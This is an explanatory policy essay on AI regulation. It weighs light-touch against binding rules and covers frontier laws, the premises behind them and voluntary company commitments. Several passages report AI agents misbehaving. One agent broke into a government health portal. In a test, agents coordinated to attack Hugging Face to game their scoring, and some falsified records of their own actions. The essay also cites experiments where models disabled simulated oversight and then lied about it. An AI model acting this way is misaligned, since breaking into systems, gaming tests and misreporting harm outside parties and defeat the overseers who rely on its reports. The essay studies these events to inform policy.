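# Whether to legislate on AI now: the safety case against light-touch regulation, and the replies

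## Light-touch regulation and its alternatives

Light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means governing the technology with few or no new binding duties, relying instead on guidance, AI companies' safety promises, and existing laws. The alternative is to pass a law that sets duties for AI, penalties for breaching them, and a body that can enforce them. The European Union passed such a law in 2024. The UK and the US Congress did not, though three American states have since passed laws of their own.

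The American Action Forum's *Regulatory Approaches to AI* makes the usual case that light-touch regulation leaves room for experiment and investment while a technology is young, and gives public agencies time to learn about the risks. Critics who fear catastrophic harm reply that, in the meantime, the companies building the most powerful systems decide for themselves what is safe enough. These critics want binding rules before the harm occurs.

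A security breach in 2026 gave both sides a case to argue over. In June, an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer rather than only answering questions) from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government health portal. OpenAI told the Australian government in September. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that by November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was promising legislated safety standards and a regulator to enforce them.

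### Models, developers and deployers

Much of the AI in daily use does one job, such as filtering spam. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), distinguishes these task-specific systems from those built on a "foundation model", which is trained on a large amount of data and can perform many tasks. EU law calls much the same thing a "general-purpose model". The EU term is more useful here because what matters to a regulator is that people can use one model for many purposes in many sectors. The same model may draft contracts for a law firm, summarise patient notes in a clinic and write software for a bank.

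Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Australian government documents define the term in nearly the same way, as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability. The models that qualify change as capabilities improve, so people drafting a statute need a more stable, measurable stand-in. A common choice is a compute threshold, which brings a model under the law once its training has used more than a set number of calculations. Illinois combines heavy computing power with annual revenue above $500 million, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

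The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or uses it in a business or public service. A hospital that buys a note-taking assistant is a deployer, and the developer of the underlying model may never have heard of the hospital. One firm can be both. OpenAI, for example, offers its own models through ChatGPT. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, a policy statement from before the November announcement, makes a similar distinction between "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its makers built it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody uses the system.

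Much of the dispute over AI law is about whether developers or deployers should carry the duties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers in the UK have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often smaller and less able to spot or prevent dangers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, likewise complained that regulation tends to focus only on downstream users, in *Does the UK need an AI Act?*, a collection of expert views published by the New Statesman in June 2025.

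The Australian breach seems to have involved no deployer, so a law that bound only deployers would have applied to nobody. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's remedy was extra monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if the model accesses the internet in a way it should not (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

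Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), describes such models as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Anyone with a copy can become a deployer, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

### Four positions

Suppose a developer finds in its own tests that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and wants to release it next month. What happens next depends on which of four positions the government has taken.

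The lightest approach is to rely on voluntary commitments, which are companies' public promises about safety that no law obliges them to make or keep. The developer decides whether to release a model by consulting its own published policy. It may first invite outsiders to test the model. In the UK, these would probably come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. AISI is not a regulator, so if it thought the model too dangerous and the company disagreed, the company's view would prevail. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the two assessments differ. Sometimes a government drafts the text that companies then choose to follow, as the Australian Government (2024) did with its Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

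A government may instead rely on existing law and take a regulator-led approach, under which each regulator (finance, medicines, data protection and so on) uses its own powers over AI in its own sector. Nobody has to approve the network-breaking model itself. Legal duties begin when someone uses the model in an activity that the law already covers. A bank that uses it answers to the financial regulator, and a criminal who uses it to break into a company's servers commits the same offence as with any other tool. The UK chose this approach in 2023, and the Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* defends it as a way to fit measures to the needs and risks of each part of the economy.

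The third position is to start with a gap analysis, a review of existing law to find which AI harms it fails to cover, and to pass AI-specific law only as a last resort. Officials would ask whether the law on computer crime, negligence or product safety already gives the developer enough reason to hold the model back. Where they found a gap, they would try to amend the existing statute before writing a new one. Australia's Treasury reviewed consumer law in this way and found that people who buy AI products have the same protections as people who buy anything else, with only minor points to clarify. The Australian Government also planned for existing regulators to report gaps to its new AI Safety Institute, and said it would step in if more regulation proved necessary.

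Hardly anyone objects to reviewing existing law, and a review can end in a call for new law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reviewed the UK's arrangements, identified ten critical gaps and called for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether existing law protected human rights well enough, concluded that it did not, and recommended an AI bill and a new regulator. The gap-analysis position differs in requiring that the review come before any new law and that those who want new law first show a gap in existing law.

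The last position is to adopt binding rules now, meaning duties set in or under a statute, with a body that can enforce them and a penalty for breach. Australia's November plan includes all three, although the government has not yet said how large the penalties would be. Under such rules, the developer in the example would have legal duties whatever it thought of the risk. Depending on the statute, it might have to write an assessment, report to a regulator or let outsiders run a test.

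Supporters of binding rules disagree about scope. Some want rules only for frontier developers. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) reports that the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised rules for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models, and that the government has introduced no such legislation. Others want rules for all high-risk AI, whoever made it. Australia proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings in 2024 but later set them aside. The EU's AI Act, which the Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* calls the first comprehensive AI regulation in the world, sorts systems by level of risk and also sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

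A law on high-risk uses could cover a modest program that screens job applicants, but a frontier law would not. The high-risk law may not cover a frontier model until someone puts it to use, whereas a frontier law can cover the model while it is still in its developer's laboratory.

### Combining the positions

A government can hold several of these positions at once, for different kinds of AI. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute, recommended such a mixture in the New Statesman. He would leave most uses of AI to the sector regulators, give those regulators more money, technical skill and legal powers, and add a narrow bill for frontier models. AISI would go on testing and stay out of enforcement. Petr Baudis, chief technology officer of the software company Rossum, drew a similar line in Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap*, reserving central intervention for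 risks to society as a whole. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee goes further and lists five approaches that may all be needed together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm
- an international convention on AI safety

Two of the positions conflict when applied to the same risk, since parliament cannot both pass a law on dangerous frontier models now and wait for a gap analysis first. But someone can consistently favour gap analysis for recruitment software and binding rules for frontier developers.

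A regulator-led system can be strict, because "light-touch" describes the weight of the duties and "regulator-led" describes who applies them. Australia, for example, already deals with some AI harms through enforceable industry codes under its Online Safety Act 2021, without an AI statute. Commentators often treat the two terms as interchangeable, perhaps because the UK's approach has been both. It is light-touch because the five principles that UK regulators apply to AI (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability) have no statutory force.

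Light-touch regulation can also take the form of a statute. According to the American Action Forum, US senator Ted Cruz was working on a light-touch framework in legislation and had floated a federal "sandbox" in which companies could try out AI products without an early compliance burden. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October 2026 that they had not yet used the power. Knowing that a country has passed an AI law is therefore of little use without knowing what the law requires and of whom.

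### Who holds which position

The EU favours binding rules for all high-risk AI. The UK has relied on its regulators and on voluntary testing, though its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee in September that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. Australia has moved from relying on existing law towards binding duties for frontier companies. In the US, the Trump administration has sought a regulatory environment more favourable to AI businesses, while several states have gone the other way. When the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, signed his state's bill, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing something similar.

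Outside government, campaigners worried about catastrophic risk mainly want binding rules for frontier developers. Rights advocates want broader binding rules, and the two groups are less natural allies than they seem. Birtwistle criticised the British government's planned frontier bill as extremely narrow because he thinks a bill should be judged by whether it deals with everyday harms such as bias and fraud. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords and a digital rights activist, would regulate the uses of AI in health, education or transport rather than the technology itself.

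Industry has no single view. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable systems, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed him, as Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts. In October 2026 Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support a mandatory scheme for reporting incidents like the June breach. General support for regulation commits a company to little, however, and does not show whether it will back a particular bill. Smaller technology firms also disagree. Jane Smith of the data company ThoughtSpot told Computer Weekly that regulation "legitimises industry and fuels adoption", while Baudis feared that sweeping legislation passed too quickly would harm British competitiveness.

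Free-market writers and institutes favor light regulation. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, take Adam Thierer as the representative libertarian. Under his "permissionless innovation", government would only enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning non-binding standards and guidance. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance*, welcomed the Trump administration's wish for friendlier rules as a way to strengthen America's position in the world.

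### Where the law stood in December 2026

Australia had announced six safety duties for frontier AI firms but had not made them law. EconoTimes reported in *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. Two weeks later, Dynamic Business reported in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* that the regulator was still only a proposal. The entry for the US federal government needs a qualification because Congress has legislated against AI deepfakes, though it has passed nothing to match the frontier laws of the three states.

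| Jurisdiction | AI-specific statute | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | In force since 2024 |
| California | SB 53 | Signed in late 2025 |
| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Signed in late 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026 |
| United States (federal) | None on frontier AI | State laws only |
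| United Kingdom | No AI act | Existing law, with voluntary testing by AISI |
| Australia | None yet | Frontier duties announced in November 2026, not yet legislated |

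## The argument that humanity's future needs binding rules

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws before any AI system had caused a catastrophe, and supporters of those laws think that is the right order. Their argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.
2. Developers' incentives and promises will not keep the risk at a level society would accept.
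3. Existing law and sector regulators cannot fill the gap.
4. Waiting costs more than it teaches.
5. Legislators can write a workable law at acceptable cost, and a single country can usefully pass it.

The conclusion that governments should adopt binding rules now follows only if all five premises hold. Anyone who rejects premise 2 can rely on voluntary commitments, and anyone who rejects premise 3 can ask regulators to use the powers they already have. Anyone who rejects premise 4 would want a gap analysis first. Rejecting only premise 5 is the least comfortable position, because it means accepting that the danger is real but thinking a law would not help.

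Premise 3 is the most factual, because lawyers can read the statutes and work out what they cover. The other four mix fact with judgement. Premise 1 is a claim about what AI might do, but deciding how likely a disaster must be before a government should act requires a value judgement. For premise 2, researchers can study how companies behave, but their studies can't show how much risk society ought to accept. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024), for example, argues that AI laboratories invest too little in safety because they are racing competitors and are unlikely to bear the consequences of any harm to society. Premises 4 and 5 depend on predictions about what a delay would reveal and what a law would achieve, and on how one weighs burdens that fall on different people.

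If premise 1 is false, the other four lose most of their urgency.

### Future generations and people now alive

Some critics care about premise 1 mainly because of people not yet born. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) is worse than the deaths it causes, because later generations also lose everything they would have had. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that ten thousand trillion lives lie ahead if the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years and each lives for a century. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). By that arithmetic, almost any law that reduced the risk would be worth passing.

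Bostrom also gives a reason to act early. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites his view that an unfriendly superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. If he is right, a law passed after such an AI was built could not undo the mistake.

Many people reject this reasoning, some because they doubt that a government owes anything to people who may never exist, and others because they distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number. Most critics of light-touch regulation do not have to win that dispute, because the risks to people alive today are enough to justify binding rules.

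*AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) reports a survey in which 64 experts in AI and governance rated threats to Australia over the following five years. They put the chance of harm from a laboratory losing control of an AI system at 10 to 20 per cent. This risk is comparable in likelihood and consequence to that of a pandemic, as rated in the UK government's risk assessment. The experts gave a 40 to 50 per cent chance of harm from AI that makes dangerous capabilities, such as building bioweapons, available to more people. If that happened, they expected between 201 and 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage, each year in Australia.

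These percentages are personal judgements of the chance of any harm above nine deaths or $20 million, not of human extinction. But governments already plan for dangers of this size. A health minister, for example, can buy vaccines without first settling what we owe to people not yet born.

The two versions of the argument, one counting only people alive today and the other also counting future generations, lead to different conclusions when the probability of extinction is very small. A one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone alive dies amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which is serious even without counting future people. At one in a billion, the figure is eight expected deaths, and only the version that counts future generations still calls for great sacrifice.

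Counting only the living also gives more weight to what they lose through delay, such as a medicine that arrives too late for them. Some optimists go further and argue that advanced AI would protect humanity from other threats to its survival. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes versions of this argument to five speakers. If they are right, slowing AI down also carries a catastrophic risk. Their argument is strong against stopping AI altogether but weak against making developers test a model before they release it.

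### How severe and how certain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest scientific review of premise 1. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report recommends no particular policy. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible because they expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report does not take a side. It describes the likelihood of the risk as uncertain and says the harm could be extreme.

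They argue that an AI system could cause loss of control only if it had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the chance. They found early signs of the ability in laboratory experiments, where models told to reach a goal at all costs had disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a model that behaved well in a test might not do so afterwards. But they concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, since agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps towards copying themselves, such as passing identity checks.

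Premise 1 rests on the risk of deliberate misuse as well as loss of control. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to judge how far the difficulty of getting materials would hold novices back. Even so, someone who thinks runaway AI is science fiction can accept premise 1 because of the risk of misuse.

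Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, and some of it is now out of date. In July 2026, the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI warned in its first report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). A few days later, the behaviour of OpenAI's agents illustrated the problem.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

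In July 2026, while testing how well its models could attack software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

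Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight in the test's design. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

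The episode fell well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and the attack wound down on 12 July as many of their runs ended. Yet all three conditions were present to some degree: the agents together achieved things that none could have managed alone, they used those abilities against their instructions, and gaps in the test environment let them do it. They also coordinated an attack over several days, which is well beyond what Bengio and colleagues had judged agents capable of a few months earlier.

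Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal of material important to their conclusions.

Other incidents make the intrusion harder to treat as a freak event. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Researchers told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security would not be enough to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

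### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against premise 1 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to change society profoundly, but they think governments should treat it as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies.

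*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes between what a model can do and what people let it do. It argues that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which gives society many chances to step in. On this view, an organisation will not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

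A more intelligent system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem on which people have advantages, because people can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of deceit.

They would also put the defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so spam filters and secure browsers do more good than limits on what the model will write. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot on making a pathogen still has to obtain materials and equipment, and governments can tighten the checks on both, which work equally well against an attacker who has never used AI.

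They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements resolved the doubt. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement taken today can reveal how the next decade will go. They also argue that no one has good grounds for putting a number on the risk of AI catastrophe. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players work out odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no agreed rules to calculate from, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

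Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring developers to get a licence would do that, but funding better cyber defences would not. If the fear of superintelligence is mistaken, licences could also make matters worse, because they would concentrate power in a few companies and a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing society to withstand and recover from shocks, whatever their source.

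A year later they took up the subject again, in reply to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Derek Thompson, a journalist, agreed with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but thought its risks abnormal enough for governments to keep some products off the market. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan set out three features that make an intervention harder to justify:

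- It acts on harm that people expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It burdens companies for what malicious users might do with their tools.
- It bypasses the normal process of lawmaking.

They add that restrictions on powerful AI would have to keep getting harsher, because anyone can download models that are only months behind the best.

These objections are stronger against some binding rules than others. A statute that parliament has debated and passed does not bypass lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers, duties to report incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers, because they think these measures help however AI develops. They also accept much of premise 2, since they regard races to the bottom on safety as very common in industry and well suited to regulation. They mainly object to licensing and to bans on open-weight models,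 so their argument gives little reason to oppose a frontier law built around disclosure.

### Acting under uncertainty

In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster, denies that "speculative" risks form a separate class. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters have differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The project also points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to worry about that.

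Their second reply is better. Even if the distinction holds, they argue, being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. They recall early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. Waiting for proof meant waiting until the virus had spread. The example shows that a speculative risk isn't necessarily safe to ignore, but it can't show that every alarm deserves a response, and the group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet.

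Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this reply mostly talked past them, and declined to rebut it point by point.

Events in the summer of 2026 count against another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, the claim that risks arise only at deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, with no customer involved. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists the June breach of the Australian health portal as a further incident. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that running an agent on a company's own computers is already a kind of deployment. But then the safety rules they accept for deployers should also apply inside the laboratory, which is much of what supporters of frontier laws want. They might make the stronger reply that the test did its job, because it exposed the fault before anyone had trusted these agents with anything important. However,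 this assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much premise 1 can justify. The premise holds as a claim that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, because saying the risk may be zero doesn't rule it out. Winter and Bullock assume even less than this. Their argument needs only a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, along with deep uncertainty about what such AI would do. They conclude that governments should build their capacity to regulate, a much milder step than restricting models now.

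Someone can accept premise 1 without supporting tighter rules. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis but suggests that their policy conclusions may still be correct. It argues that AI's power makes it more dangerous for the West to slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up.

### Present harms

Other critics accept that catastrophe is possible but object to the attention it gets. In an opinion essay in Undark, the writer asks why the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to focus on existential risk, and suggests one reason may be that warning of a hypothetical threat demands far less of them than dealing with the harm their products do now. On this view, a law on frontier AI might suit the industry if it kept parliament busy with superintelligence while biased hiring software and deepfakes went unregulated.

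Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In an experiment with 10,800 people, they found that apocalyptic warnings did not draw attention away from present dangers. Participants still gave priority to bias, misinformation and job losses. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the result as a reason to assume that claims of distraction are generally false.

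That goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public care about. People can worry about two things at once, but legislative time is scarce, and an experiment on individuals cannot show how ministers will spend it. The AI Futures Project offers some evidence on where effort goes. Its members estimate that papers on matters such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences, and that most of the AI bills in American states concerned present harms. When they wrote, no law aimed at catastrophic misalignment had passed. The three state frontier laws have since changed that, but they are little evidence that catastrophic risk has taken over the agenda.

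Doubt about catastrophe also does not excuse inaction on AI's other harms. A review in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell points out that the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone persuaded by the essay has a reason to oppose certain laws on frontier AI, but not to leave recruitment software unregulated.

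### Who should decide

A separate argument for binding rules concerns legitimacy and does not depend on the size of the danger. When a developer releases a model that might help someone build a weapon, or runs a test from which agents might escape, people outside the company bear the risk. They have not agreed to it, and most will never hear of the decision. On this view, a company could judge the risk perfectly and still have no authority to impose it on them. Elected bodies decide how safe a nuclear power station has to be, and proponents of this argument think elected bodies should also set the safety standard for frontier AI.

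The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a version of this case when the scientific panel published its findings. He warned that governments and the public lose influence over where AI leads for as long as it develops without common rules, and his message to governments was "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In the British parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel framed the issue as one of sovereignty when he introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, telling colleagues that "we need to take back control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

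Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to legitimacy, but to argue against restrictions. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's earlier AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was overstepping its authority. If government must justify every limit on freedom to people who do not share its fears, a law based on a disputed forecast is harder to justify.

But a company that releases a model because it considers the danger remote is also acting on a belief that reasonable people can reject, and others will be harmed if the company is wrong. The principle protects people from having the state force a contested belief on them, and it is not obvious why they should have less protection when a company does the same.

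Even so, the argument from legitimacy supports strict rules less than its supporters hope, because it requires only that an elected body make the decision. A parliament that studied frontier AI, debated it and voted to leave developers alone would fully satisfy it. The argument particularly supports duties of disclosure, since parliament would need to know what developers know to decide properly. It is much less relevant to whether a regulator should be able to block a release.

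Public opinion has the same limitation. A government can cite public worry as a reason to take up the subject, but worry does not show which law is right. Of two equally alarmed people, one may want a ban on superintelligence and the other better enforcement against deepfakes. The people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment cared most about present harms, so a parliament that took its priorities from them would probably address those before frontier models. Experts' worry is not much more specific. In a survey reported by The Strategist, between 78 and 93 per cent of experts, depending on the threat, rated Australia's measures as inadequate. That judgement could support a weak frontier law, a strong one, or just a better-funded security agency.

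## Why critics distrust voluntary commitments

According to premise 2, developers' incentives and promises will not keep the risk at a level society would accept. The argument is that a company loses out if it is careful when its competitors are not, so someone can accept the premise without thinking badly of the people who run AI companies.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to finish a powerful model. A careful company tests its model fully and fixes the faults before releasing it, while a fast company releases its model at once. The table shows how well each company does, with company A's score first.

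| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two companies, A and B, can each be careful or fast. If B is careful, A scores 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast, because it reaches customers first. If B is fast, A scores 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are fast and score 1, when they could have scored 3 by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't help, since in this game a company loses nothing by breaking its word.

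Now suppose a law takes 2 points from any company that goes fast. Against a careful rival, the fast company scores 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful. Against a fast rival, it scores −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by being careful. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, so both companies score 3 and neither loses points. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone.

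Going fast gains a company exactly 1 point in either case, so any penalty above 1 would work if every offender were caught. If a regulator catches only two offenders in five, a company can expect to lose just 0.8 points on average from a penalty of 2, so it still gains by going fast.

The model leaves out several things that could make companies more careful without a law. A bank or hospital may prefer a supplier with a good safety record, and if a bad reputation loses a company more than 1 point, it has the same effect as the penalty. Companies also face the same rivals again with each new AI model. A company that goes fast once gains 1 point, but if its rival then goes fast in every later round, the company loses 2 points in each of those rounds. The prospect of that loss can keep both companies careful if each gives the next round at least a third of the weight it gives the present one.

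The threat of retaliation can hold companies to a voluntary commitment only if each can see what the other is doing, which is hard when the risky work happens inside a laboratory. They must also expect the competition to continue. A company that thinks the first superintelligence will decide the race for good has little reason to fear retaliation later.

The table also omits the possibility that B is in a country the law doesn't reach, which weakens the case for a law. If B then goes fast, A still does better by obeying, but it scores 0 while B scores 4. Counting harm to the public would strengthen the case, because the table scores only the companies and the public bears much of the harm from a bad release.

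### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight safety commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do. They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, research social risks, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

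Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and gave a company a point whenever its own published documents showed it had passed. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

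The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The weakest category was the security of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies averaged 17 per cent in this category, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Some of the firms that scored zero mostly build on other companies' models and have few weights to guard. The average also understates the record of the companies that a frontier law would cover. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and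 Google, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies.

The study is better evidence that nobody could check the promises than that companies broke them. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, and Wang and colleagues found some of the wording too vague to test. It is unclear, for example, what would count as failing to "advance" privacy. They also could not tell whether companies had done anything they would not have done anyway.

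The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, dealt more directly with catastrophe. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do about them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

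Many companies kept the first promise, which was to publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had done so. But the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai signed in Seoul and still had no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Grading the companies

The institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where none did better than a D+.

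According to the findings behind the grades, almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A few weeks after the experts received that evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A company can therefore keep a promise to test its models before public release and still miss a danger that arises earlier.

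The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it based its grades mainly on public information, could not verify what companies told it, and often could not distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

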